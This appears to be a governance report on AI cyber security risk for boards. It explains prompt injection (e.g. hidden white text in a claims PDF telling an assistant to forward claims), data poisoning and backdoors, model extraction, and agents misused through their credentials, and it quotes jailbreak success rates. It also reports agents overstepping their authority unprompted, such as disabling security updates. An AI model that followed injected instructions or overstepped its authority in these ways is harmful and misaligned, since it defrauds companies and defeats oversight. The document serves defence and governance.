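# Governing AI cyber security risk: boards, embedded management and the design of an organisation's AI security architecture

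## Background: AI security risks and how companies control risk

AI cyber security risk is the chance of loss from attacks on AI systems, from attacks that people carry out through or with those systems, or from the systems exceeding their authorised access. Much of this is ordinary cyber security risk, because an AI system runs on servers, holds passwords and depends on other companies' software, all of which intruders can attack in familiar ways. But an AI system also learns its behaviour from data and acts on the text it is given, so an attacker who controls either can do harm without breaking into anything.

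Companies have an established way of controlling risk, in which a board of directors sets limits, managers work within them, and auditors check that they do. Who should handle the security of AI systems within that arrangement is less clear. Under *embedded management*, the teams that build, buy or run an AI system handle its security as part of their ordinary work. A company can combine this with a *separate oversight function*, a unit outside those teams that sets rules for them, challenges their decisions and reports on them.

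### Four kinds of attack

The most detailed public vocabulary for attacks on AI comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops standards and guidance for technology. NIST (2026) released a draft of its latest taxonomy on 9 November 2026, with a new index of attacks on AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools and accounts as well as answering questions. Comments are open until 18 December, so details may change. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The last final edition, which has the same title (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), also indexes attacks by what they damage: the system's availability, the integrity of its output, the privacy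 of data, or the restrictions on its use. It has a further heading for attacks through suppliers.

The new draft uses "super intelligence", or "SI", where earlier editions used "AI". An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to make this change. Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, pointed out that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. "AI" is also the clearer term, because developers typically reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

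**Prompt injection** is an attack that hides instructions in text or other content that an AI system reads. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppose an insurer uses an AI assistant to summarise claims. A claimant sends a PDF with a line of white text on a white background that tells the assistant to forward the last ten claims to an outside address. The claims handler sees nothing odd, and the assistant may follow the instruction. This is indirect prompt injection. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines it by where the instructions sit, which is in a document, tool result, ticket or page that an agent retrieves. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the system.

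Prompt injection is unusually versatile. Vassilev and colleagues list it under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, more headings than any other attack in their index. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, also ranks it first among risks to language-model applications. However, Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported that ranking in August alongside a short record of incidents, so directors should read it as an expert judgement of danger rather than a count of losses.

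**Data poisoning** is tampering with the data a system learns from. For example, a bank might train a fraud detector on past transfers that its staff have labelled as honest or fraudulent. A dishonest employee could relabel a few hundred fraudulent transfers that share a pattern as honest. The detector would learn to accept that pattern but stay accurate on everything else, so a test of average performance would not reveal the problem. Attackers can also poison data to make the whole system unreliable, or to plant a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that changes the system's behaviour only when it appears in the input.

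**Theft of a model** can happen in two ways. An intruder can copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. One engineer's stolen credentials might be enough to get them. The other method, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction, is to query the model and train another on its answers. For example, a rival could buy access to a company's contract-review model, send it several hundred thousand clauses, and use the answers to train a low-cost imitation. Weight theft matters most to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because the weights are much of what they own.

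**Abuse of an agent's accounts** means using the agent's own permissions to harm the company. For example, if a purchasing agent can read supplier emails and issue payments, an attacker can issue payments too by stealing the agent's login or steering it with a prompt injection in an invoice. Vassilev and colleagues' index has a related entry for attacks that compromise the resources connected to a generative AI system. The damage from such an attack depends on the agent's authority exposure, meaning its data access, reach into workflows and rights to act.

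An agent can also overstep with no attacker present. In October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), named this a "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They define it as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor any adversary directed, and in doing so compromises the policies, controls or security measures around it. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is about attackers and excludes failures without an adversary. A company that listed its AI security risks from that taxonomy alone would therefore miss the mistakes that agents with wide permissions make on their own.

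### Governance, management and assurance

Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should tolerate, because that depends too much on what the organisation does. The company has to decide this itself as part of *governance*, which means setting direction and limits, assigning authority, and checking that management keeps to them. The board is ultimately responsible for governance. *Management* is deciding and acting within those limits from day to day. A *control* is any action that people in the company take to manage a risk, such as setting a spending cap or requiring a second signature. *Assurance* consists of evidence-backed statements, from people independent of the work, that controls and governance are effective.

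Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent to reorder stock. The board provides governance by resolving that no agent may commit more than £50,000 in a day without a person's approval. The head of purchasing provides management by capping the agent's payment account at £50,000, choosing the suppliers it may buy from and dealing with its alerts. An auditor later provides assurance by testing whether the limit holds and reporting what she finds. She places orders for £50,001 in a test environment, tries splitting one large order into several small ones, and checks who can raise the cap and whether anyone has done so. She may find that the cap applies to each account separately and that the agent has two accounts, which would let it exceed the board's limit. The head of purchasing should also run these tests, but the auditor's report gives the board stronger evidence because she is not checking her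 own work.

The £50,000 limit expresses the board's risk appetite, the amount and kind of loss it is willing to risk in pursuit of its aims. The limit is useful because an auditor can test it. If the board had said only that it had "a low appetite for AI risk", the head of purchasing would have had to guess at a number and the auditor would have had nothing to measure against. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, likewise describes assurance as a statement based on a comparison with established criteria.

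### The board and the functions below it

The board of directors is the highest body in a company and answers to shareholders and others with a stake in it. It usually delegates closer scrutiny of particular matters to committees of its members, such as an audit or risk committee. The board gives day-to-day authority to the chief executive, who is also its main source of information about the business.

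The chief information officer (CIO) and the chief information security officer (CISO), both under the chief executive, matter especially for AI. The CIO runs the company's information systems, and so often helps buy and connect AI tools. The CISO leads the company's information security. The risk function, often under a chief risk officer, keeps an overall view of the company's risks, from bad loans to floods, and makes sure departments describe and measure them in comparable ways.

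Internal audit is a group of employees who examine how well the rest of the company governs itself and manages its risks. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) wants the head of this group, the chief audit executive, to report primarily to the board so that the group stays independent of the managers it examines. The board hires and dismisses the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan, and holds meetings with the executive without management present. Outside auditors can provide further assurance if the board requests it or a regulator requires it.

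### The three lines model

Companies usually divide risk work among these people using the three lines model. The *first line* includes the staff who deliver the company's products and services and the departments that support them, and it manages the risks of that work. The *second line* consists of specialists who help with those risks, monitor them and challenge how the first line handles them. Internal audit is the *third line*. In the retailer's case, the purchasing department is in the first line. A security specialist who writes the rule that every agent must have a spending cap, and who asks why this one needs two accounts, is doing second-line work. The auditor who tests the cap is in the third line.

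The origin of the three lines of defence model is unclear. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, traces the first explicit mentions to 2003, one of them in a report by Britain's financial regulator. The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when banking supervisors began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022, however, Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or the AI research laboratories had adopted it, though the technology companies did appear to have internal auditors.

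The IIA had published its own version in 2013, as the "three lines of defense". The IIA (2020) dropped "of defense" when it revised the model because, according to *IIA Issues Important Update to Three Lines Model* (2020), decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defence. In the revised model, the lines are roles, not departments or stages in a sequence. A company may separate first- and second-line roles or give one team, or even one person, duties in both. For example, the IIA counts information and technology security among the concerns of the second line, but a CISO's staff may also do operational work, such as running firewalls and answering alarms.

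The IIA is strict only about independence. Second-line specialists may report directly to the board, and some regulators require it, but the IIA holds that they are never fully independent of management because their advice and challenge form part of management's decisions. Only internal audit has that independence, but auditors lose it for any activity they have recently run and cannot give assurance on that activity. If the retailer's auditor had helped design the spending cap, someone else would have to test it.

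On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced its 2020 paper with a new statement. The IIA's *Statements of Position* page presents the board as the statement's main audience and stresses safeguards for when a chief audit executive takes on second-line duties. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) confirms that the core structure is the same; most of the additions concern accountability, independence and coordination. Protecht's commentary *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) is more critical. It finds no material change in the model, but says the IIA's companion statement on enterprise risk may expand audit into work that risk departments commonly do. Both organisations have an interest here, since the IIA represents auditors and Protecht sells risk-management software to risk departments.

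The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk and found none. There is some support for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. Critics reviewed by Schuett argue that the first line's incentives favour profit over caution, and that second-line staff are often too close to the people they challenge, or know too little to challenge them. They add that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show, and that when several groups are in charge, each may assume that another is watching. Schuett does not think these faults are fatal to the model, and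 argues that its results depend mostly on how a company puts it into practice.

### Two open questions

The model does not specify how information about AI security risk reaches the board. The head of purchasing knows what the agent can spend, and a security engineer knows how an outsider might trick it. A director knows neither until someone combines the two facts and reports them in a form the board can act on. The information might come through the chief executive, a CISO or chief risk officer with a direct line to the board, a committee, or an audit report, and it can be delayed or softened in different ways on each route. Few companies combine these reports well. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a briefing for directors, cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals. Only 9% said that their organisation had a mature system for combining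 the work of its different checkers, and another 60% worked in organisations that had barely begun or had not started.

The other question is whether the people who build and run AI systems should handle the risk themselves, or whether people outside their teams should. The purchasing department understands its agent and can change the agent's permissions the same day, but it also has to keep goods in stock. An outside specialist doesn't have that competing duty, but may not learn about the second account until the auditor finds it.

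## What sets AI security risk apart from other cyber risk

The more AI security differs from the security work companies already do, the more special organisation it needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. It argues that AI systems share many threats with other IT systems, so familiar practices such as giving each account as little access as possible and keeping several layers of defence also apply to AI.

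Four differences might still justify treating AI security risk as a special case. AI systems take in instructions and data through one channel, their behaviour varies between runs, their suppliers can change them without asking the customer, and agents act with valid credentials. All four have precedents in ordinary security, but the single channel differs most from its precedents.

### Instructions and data in one channel

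Web programmers have dealt with a similar-looking problem, called SQL injection, since the 1990s. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a shop's website builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into the search box, a visitor who types SQL instead of a product name may be able to retrieve every customer's address. A technique called the parameterised query prevents this. The programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the visitor's text. The database treats anything in the slot as a value to look up, so the text cannot become a command, however the attacker words it.

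In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous. A parameterised query can keep commands separate from values because the database distinguishes between them, but a language model has no such boundary. It only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both the insurer's instructions and the claimant's PDF with its hidden line.

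Developers can defend against prompt injection by training a model to favour its operator's instructions, marking outside material as data, or scanning that material for attacks. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. Filters that block known phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

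Test results since then show low failure rates in some settings and much higher ones in others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker generated, or about one in 2,000. Even that rate leaves a risk, because an attacker may be able to make thousands of attempts cheaply. The model failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

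In Anthropic's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate of attacks varied with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company therefore cannot judge its own risk from a supplier's best figure and needs results for the setting in which it will use the model.

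OpenAI has likened prompt injection to social engineering, in which a fraudster deceives a person, and on that view the risk is old. The Decoder objected that companies can train people to resist deception, whereas prompt injection is a technical flaw that the developer has to fix. The comparison is still useful for a company that only uses AI. A finance department requires a second signature on large payments because its clerks may miss a forged invoice. David C recommends similar protection for AI, with ordinary software rules that limit what the system can do, whatever the model produces. One such rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing text from an outside party should have only that party's privileges. An assistant that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to the payment system.

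AI introduces software that outsiders can deceive much as they deceive people, through prompt injection. No patch fully fixes this, so it is a residual risk, one that remains after a company has applied its controls. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a job if the company cannot tolerate this risk. The history of SQL injection gives companies some reason to act quickly. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had adopted the fix, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build AI into most of their applications.

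### Behaviour that varies between runs

Ordinary software usually produces the same output from the same input. A language model commonly chooses each token at random from the likely candidates, so an agent may act differently on identical requests. According to ASD's ACSC, differences in the surrounding text or the agent's environment can also change what the agent does.

Small variations in an AI model's decisions add up over a long task. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), describes two customers who repeated a scan with the same code and model and got different numbers of findings. If each decision has at most a 99% chance of coming out the same way twice, the chance that two runs of 100 decisions match throughout is at most 0.99^100, or about 37%. For runs of 500 decisions, it is less than 1%. Turning down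 the model's randomness helps, but the study found more benefit in leaving fewer decisions to the model, for example by sorting files with fixed rules and capping the number of steps.

Such variation can reverse the result of a security test. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes two runs of the same attack on an agent that used Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. The server, task, tools and hidden instruction were the same, but the runs had different seeds, the numbers that start off a computer's random choices. The attack failed in one run and succeeded in the other, and each run gave the same results when the researchers repeated it with its own seed. A supplier could therefore show a customer the favourable run repeatedly, but this would be weak evidence that the agent is secure.

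*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this problem to the "flaky tests" of conventional software, which pass one day and fail the next although nobody has changed the program. The difference is one of degree, but it changes how much testing an auditor needs. Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent follows a hidden instruction in one run out of 50. An auditor who tests it once has a 98% chance of seeing it pass. She would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends repeating each task and reporting the worst result, the spread and the frequency of serious failures, because an average can hide all three. A director who reads that an agent "passed its security test" should ask how many times the test was run.

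### Changes that nobody in the company requested

Companies usually manage changes to important systems through *change control*, in which someone requests a change and colleagues review and test it before it goes live. This procedure can miss changes to a model that the company rents over the internet. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that providers may update a hosted model without changing its endpoint, the address to which customers send their requests. Their release notes rarely disclose which behaviour has got worse, so customers have to work out the effects afterwards. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists the typical signs: performance figures shift although nobody has changed the application, tests start to fail, and users complain.

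According to *Recursive Governance* (2026), the gap arises because a provider's release is not a change event inside the customer's organisation, so nothing triggers the procedure. The release can also undermine monitoring that compares an agent's current behaviour with a record of its approved behaviour. After an update, that record describes a model the customer no longer uses, so the monitor may raise false alarms or, worse, give false reassurance.

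When a supplier updates an AI model, the update can change how an agent responds to almost any input, including an attack that the previous version resisted. The company's earlier security tests are then out of date, and the company may not know. Companies already accept a similar supplier risk when they use online software that updates itself, but an update to an accounting package is unlikely to change how it adds up a column of figures.

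*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends pinning (staying on a fixed version of the model) wherever the provider allows it, and rerunning the company's tests after every update, however minor. *Recursive Governance* is stricter and would suspend an affected agent immediately until it passed validation again. This would prevent agents from running on an untested update, but one provider's release could stop many of a company's agents on the same day. Pinning makes the strict rule less disruptive because the company can test the new version while the old one keeps working.

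### Agents that act with valid credentials

An AI agent needs passwords, keys or similar credentials to do its work, so its harmful actions can look like its normal ones. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs show a trusted agent using its own account, which delays detection. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them.

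The attacker may even be an employee. In another of the agencies' examples, a staff member outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its account has permission to do both.

Most of this is familiar insider risk. ASD's ACSC describes a compromised agent as an insider threat, and companies have long dealt with staff who misuse their access and automated accounts that have too much of it. The remedies are also familiar. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC advised companies in August to give each agent its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, short-lived where possible. The NCSC also told them to count every key, access grant and open session as part of the agent's "blast radius", the area that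 damage could reach.

Agents make the old risk of misused access worse in two ways. Programmers can fix a confused deputy (a program tricked into misusing its access) in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". An outsider without a password may therefore be able to direct an insider's account by sending the agent an email. Agents can also work faster than people can watch them, as ASD's ACSC warns, so an agent may make hundreds of strange payments in the few hours a supervisor would take to notice a clerk's.

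### Three border cases

A company also has to decide where AI cyber security risk ends, so that each incident has one owner. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) usefully distinguish AI security from AI safety. They define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and damage to integrity. They define AI safety in terms of whether systems behave reliably, ethically, fairly, transparently and in line with human values.

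In an example from ASD's ACSC, an agent responsible for keeping servers running without interruption disables security updates because they require a restart. No attacker is involved, but this is still an AI cyber security risk because the agent acted without authorisation and left the company easier to attack. "Authorised" has to mean what the company has decided to allow, which may be less than the agent's account can technically do. The retailer's purchasing agent would therefore exceed its authority if it used its two accounts to spend more than the board's limit, even if every payment was within the software's cap.

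Oversteps of this kind seem to be rare. Anthropic found them in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored from one of its models, and they served the user's task rather than any independent goal. But that rate could still mean almost 100 oversteps in every million outputs, and an overstep can do damage even when it serves the user's task.

A chatbot that gives wrong advice is usually not an AI security risk. If an insurer's chatbot tells a customer she has 60 days to file a claim when she has 30, the insurer may have to pay, but nobody attacked the chatbot and it stayed within its permitted access. Under the definitions of Chang and colleagues, this is a reliability failure, so it belongs with the people responsible for customer service quality. It becomes a security risk if someone planted the false deadline in a document that the chatbot reads. Since the two cases look the same to the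 customer, the insurer's complaints staff need a way to refer suspicious errors to the security team. ASD's ACSC does cover wrong answers in its security guidance, for agents in critical roles that need consistent accuracy.

The hardest case to classify is an employee who pastes secrets into an unapproved tool. Say an engineer copies a faulty program into a free chatbot to debug it, and the program contains a database password. The AI system has not exceeded its access and nobody has attacked it. The engineer has broken the company's existing rules on confidential data, as he would have by uploading the file to a personal storage account, and the company can deal with the breach under those rules. However, a supplier that the company has never checked now holds the password. The chance that an attacker steals it from the chatbot is AI cyber security risk, because the loss would come from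 an attack on an AI system. The company should treat the disclosure as an ordinary data incident, replace the password, and add the chatbot to its list of AI systems that staff use.

### Authority exposure and Choi's model

In all these cases, the possible damage depends heavily on the system's authority exposure, meaning the access and rights to act that it has. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) builds an economic model around this idea. Earlier models generally implied that a company should use more AI as the technology improves, but Choi identified conditions in which a profit-maximising company should use less.

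The company in the model chooses two quantities. Deployment, α, is how widely it uses AI, and d is what it spends on defences such as monitoring and incident response. It takes three others as given: the capability of the AI system, θ; the severity of the loss if an attack succeeds, λ; and the company's readiness to make good use of AI, μ. All five are index numbers, so they have no natural unit. The company's profit is

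(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] · λαθ − d

The term (θ + μ)α is the benefit of AI, which is greater for a more capable system and a better-prepared company. The company subtracts α²/2, the rising cost of fitting AI into its work. It also subtracts the expected loss from attacks, which is the chance of a successful attack, α/(α + d), multiplied by the damage, λαθ. The chance rises with deployment, because every new agent or connection gives attackers another way in, and falls with spending on defence. The last term subtracted is the cost of defence.

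The model's main result depends on the θ in the damage term. Choi assumes that companies get value from a more capable system by giving it more access and authority, and that their controls are too immature to separate capability from authority. Authority exposure then rises in step with capability, so θ can represent both. Choi does not claim that capability in itself makes a breach worse.

To find the best level of defence, hold deployment fixed. One more unit of defence costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)². The company should keep spending until the saving has fallen to 1, which happens when α + d = α√(λθ). Therefore

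d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

This holds when λθ is above 1. Otherwise even the first unit of defence saves no more than it costs, and the company spends nothing.

With defence at this level, the chance of a successful attack is 1/√(λθ) and the expected loss is α√(λθ). Adding the defence bill gives a total security cost of α(2√(λθ) − 1). Profit then simplifies to

(θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2

It is highest where a little more deployment would add nothing, which is at

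α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Capability appears twice in this formula, once as a gain and once inside the security cost. As capability θ rises, deployment α changes at the rate 1 − √(λ/θ), so it falls until θ reaches λ and grows after that. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. He also requires λ to be less than μ + 1, because otherwise the company may do best to use no AI.

Suppose a company has λ = 4 and μ = 6. When θ = 1, √(λθ) is 2, so α = 1 + 6 + 1 − 4 = 4 and d = 4 × (2 − 1) = 4. When θ = 4, √(λθ) is 4, so α = 4 + 6 + 1 − 8 = 3 and d = 3 × (4 − 1) = 9. With the better system, the company deploys a quarter less AI and spends more than twice as much on defending it. It deploys less because the security cost of each unit rises from 3 to 7, while the benefit, before integration costs, rises only from 7 to 10.

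Now suppose the company adopts the better system but keeps the system's authority at the first level. Capability in the benefit term is 4, while authority in the damage term stays at 1. The square root is 2 again, so α = 4 + 6 + 1 − 4 = 7 and d = 7 × (2 − 1) = 7.

| | Weaker system (θ = 1) | Better system, authority rises with capability (θ = 4) | Better system, authority held (θ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
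| Deployment, α | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Defence spending, d | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Chance of a successful attack | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Expected loss from attacks | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Profit | 8 | 4.5 | 24.5 |

The chance of attack in the table covers only the exposure that AI adds, not the company's total exposure. Limiting authority gives by far the highest profit but also the highest expected loss, because the company uses so much more AI. A board that looked only at expected losses would choose the wrong option. The 24.5 is a best case because the better system must deliver its full benefit with no more access than the old one had, whereas Choi starts from the premise that many valuable uses need wider access.

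If the company cannot limit the system's authority, it should refuse the upgrade, because upgrading would cut its profit from 8 to 4.5. Capability would have to exceed 9 before upgrading paid. Choi calls this situation the sandboxing trap. The company can escape it by reducing λ, which falls as the company gets better at separating its data, limiting privileges and containing breaches. Cutting λ from 4 to 1 would also raise deployment of the better system to 7, and the paradox disappears once λ is 1 or less. But companies build up these protections over years, while they can raise d quickly. A regulator that simply ordered companies to spend more on security might therefore increase d and leave the damage from each breach much as it was. Companies also tend to ignore the losses their breaches cause customers and partners, which in the model leads them to deploy more AI than is best for society.

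This argument is theoretical and assumes that companies give more capable AI systems more authority. Choi cites surveys by IBM and the Cloud Security Alliance in which many organisations had weak access controls or gave agents too much access, but he acknowledges that the surveys "do not directly identify" this link. Companies might give excessive access to weak and strong systems alike, in which case better AI would not bring the extra damage that produces the paradox. Choi knows of no dataset that records how much authority companies give to AI systems of different capability.

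The value λ = 4 is also higher than any in Choi's illustration, which scales λ to the average cost of a data breach in each of four industries. λ is 0.71 for retail and 2.00 for healthcare, the highest of the four. At the capability level he uses, θ = 2, none of the industries is in the range where deployment falls, though healthcare is exactly on the boundary. These results depend on how he scaled the numbers, so they cannot show whether a real company is in that range.

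The model also leaves out defensive AI, which could shrink the paradox, and attackers' adaptation to more capable systems, which could enlarge it. Choi specifies that it would count against his theory if companies with high breach losses and weak control over authority steadily expanded their use of AI as it improved.

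## What the board must decide, know and answer for

A real board seldom knows how likely an attack is or how much damage one would do, so it cannot calculate the company's best level of AI use from a formula, as Choi's model company does. Instead, it governs by setting a limit on the losses it will risk, giving named people authority to act within that limit, getting information that shows whether they do, and making changes when they don't. Many companies have not even set the limit. AuditBoard, a software company, surveyed 213 people in internal audit and found that 63% of organisations had not yet defined a formal risk appetite or governance framework for their use of AI (Corporate Compliance Insights, 2025).

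### A risk appetite that managers can use

A board can also set a risk appetite that is too vague for managers to apply, such as "a low appetite for AI risk". Suppose the head of purchasing wants the retailer's reordering agent to read suppliers' emails. She cannot tell from this statement whether to allow it, and if the agent later pays a fraudster, everyone involved can claim to have followed the board's wishes.

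The retailer's board could resolve this instead:

- An AI agent that reads material from outside the company may not pay money, change a supplier's bank details or delete records unless a named employee approves the action.
- No agent may have access to more than 10,000 customer records.
- The board accepts that hidden instructions will sometimes mislead assistants that only draft and summarise, provided those assistants hold no passwords for other systems.
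- The chief executive reports any breach of these limits to the risk committee within two working days. Only the committee may grant exceptions, and they lapse after 90 days.

The figures are invented, and another company would choose others. But the head of purchasing can now answer her own question. The agent may read the emails if a person approves its payments. An auditor can test this by sending the agent a false invoice and checking whether money leaves the account. The rule on exceptions matters because busy managers otherwise weaken a limit gradually by making exceptions for urgent projects.

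In the clause about drafting assistants, the board accepts that some attacks will succeed, which it may find uncomfortable to put in writing. "Zero tolerance" would be worse, because prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and the board would have to either do without language models or pretend that it can prevent every attack. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a NIST guide to bringing technology risks before senior leaders. In their example, a university accepts that students will lose up to 10% of their laptops, because preventing the losses would probably cost more than the machines, but only if it bars sensitive data from the laptops.

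Quinn and colleagues distinguish between two statements. The risk appetite is a broad statement from the top of the organisation, and a *risk tolerance* applies it to one area as a specific limit. In one of their examples, the appetite is for email to be available for "the large majority" of the day, and the tolerance is that no interruption may last more than five minutes in core hours. Even "a low appetite" can therefore be a reasonable start, as long as someone then writes the tolerances. The danger is that the managers who must keep to the tolerances write them alone and the board never sees them.

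The guide is inconsistent about who sets risk appetite. In its text, board members do, but in its table of roles, executives such as the chief risk officer set both appetite and tolerance for the most important risks. Executives will usually have to draft the figures because they know the systems. The board should still approve those for the largest exposures, since it cannot hold managers to a limit they are free to change.

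Directors also need a figure for *risk capacity*, the most the company could lose and still survive. According to Quinn and colleagues, exceeding the risk appetite is rarely catastrophic, but exceeding capacity can threaten the company's existence. The appetite is therefore safe only if it is well below capacity.

Once the board has set a limit, it has to say who may decide what within it. The board can settle how far down the organisation each decision may be made separately from which executive should own AI security risk. At the retailer, the head of purchasing might accept any risk within her tolerance, an executive might accept a temporary breach, and only the risk committee might approve a permanent one. Quinn and colleagues distinguish between elevating a risk, so that senior people can watch it, and escalating it, so that they take over its ownership. Confusing the two can leave nobody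 managing the risk, because a manager who has put it on a slide for the board may believe she has handed it over, while the directors believe they have only been told about it.

### From one system's register to the board

Directors cannot read about every weakness in every AI system. NIST recommends a chain of *risk registers*, which list each risk with its likelihood, impact, owner and planned response. Managers combine and shorten the registers at each level until the most important risks reach the board.

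NIST released a draft revision of its guide, SP 800-221 Rev. 1, on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among the technology risks to integrate, along with cyber security, privacy and supply chains, whereas the 2023 edition referred to "artificial intelligence". The notice also announces updated material on risk culture and risk capacity, and new material on using the register for staffing decisions. According to the abstract of *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), the draft keeps the 2023 edition's central method, in which registers for individual systems feed an *enterprise risk profile* for senior leaders. The 2023 edition describes the steps, which the retailer's purchasing agent can illustrate.

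1. The purchasing team writes the risk into its own register as a cause and an effect. "We are worried about prompt injection" is too vague to analyse. "If a supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions, the agent could pay a false supplier up to £100,000 in a day through its two accounts" is specific enough.
2. The team estimates the exposure, which is the loss multiplied by its probability. If the chance is 10% a year and the team would stop the payments within a day, the exposure is 0.10 × £100,000 = £10,000 a year. The team then decides whether to accept the risk, transfer part of it to an insurer, reduce it or avoid it. Closing the second account would halve the exposure.
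3. Managers in the division collect the registers from all their systems, put the entries on one scale and remove duplicates. Without this work, "high" might mean £10,000 to one team and £1 million to another.
4. The enterprise risk officer combines the technology registers with those for other risks, such as legal and financial ones, in an *enterprise risk register*. This records three kinds of impact separately: on money, on reputation and on the company's ability to do its work. Senior finance staff work out what all the risks together would mean for cash and capital.
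5. Senior leaders pick the most important entries for the enterprise risk profile and group them by the objectives they threaten, which may concern strategy, operations, reporting or compliance. The leaders may adjust the estimates using their own judgement.
6. The board and executives use the profile to change budgets, priorities and limits. These decisions travel back down to the purchasing team, which records the results in its register.

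A serious AI risk can fail to reach the board if it is recorded as many small ones. Quinn and colleagues allow leaders to set a minimum exposure for the register, and a risk of £10,000 a year might fall below it. But if the retailer runs 20 such agents, each with that exposure, the total is £200,000 a year. If attacks on them succeed independently, the company can expect about two losses a year of £100,000 each. If all 20 use the same supplier's model and one attack works on every agent at once, it can expect a single £2 million loss about once in ten years.

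The average cost is the same in both cases, so they look identical in a register that shows only exposure. But the company could pay for the small losses out of its normal budget, while the large one might exceed its risk capacity. Quinn and colleagues recommend a separate entry for events that could happen together, such as a failure of both the website and the customer help desk. A company that uses AI should have such an entry for each model or supplier that many of its systems depend on.

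Registers should also record opportunities, which Quinn and colleagues call positive risks. Quinn and colleagues warn that a company that overlooks the benefits may spend too much on defending against the related dangers. A profile that listed only the possible losses from AI agents could also lead the board to refuse its most profitable option, as in Choi's model.

In practice, according to Quinn and colleagues, system teams often track their own risks with no mechanism for combining them, and senior managers receive either a vague risk map or more data than they can use. They add that companies seldom check whether a control has brought the risk down to an acceptable level. This omission is more serious for AI systems, because a supplier's update can undo a control that worked last month. Each entry should therefore show when someone last tested the estimate, and on which version of the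 model. A later NIST report, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), still finds that companies often improvise when they put a money value on cyber risks and add them up, sometimes with less rigour than they apply to other risks.

### Reports that can contradict management

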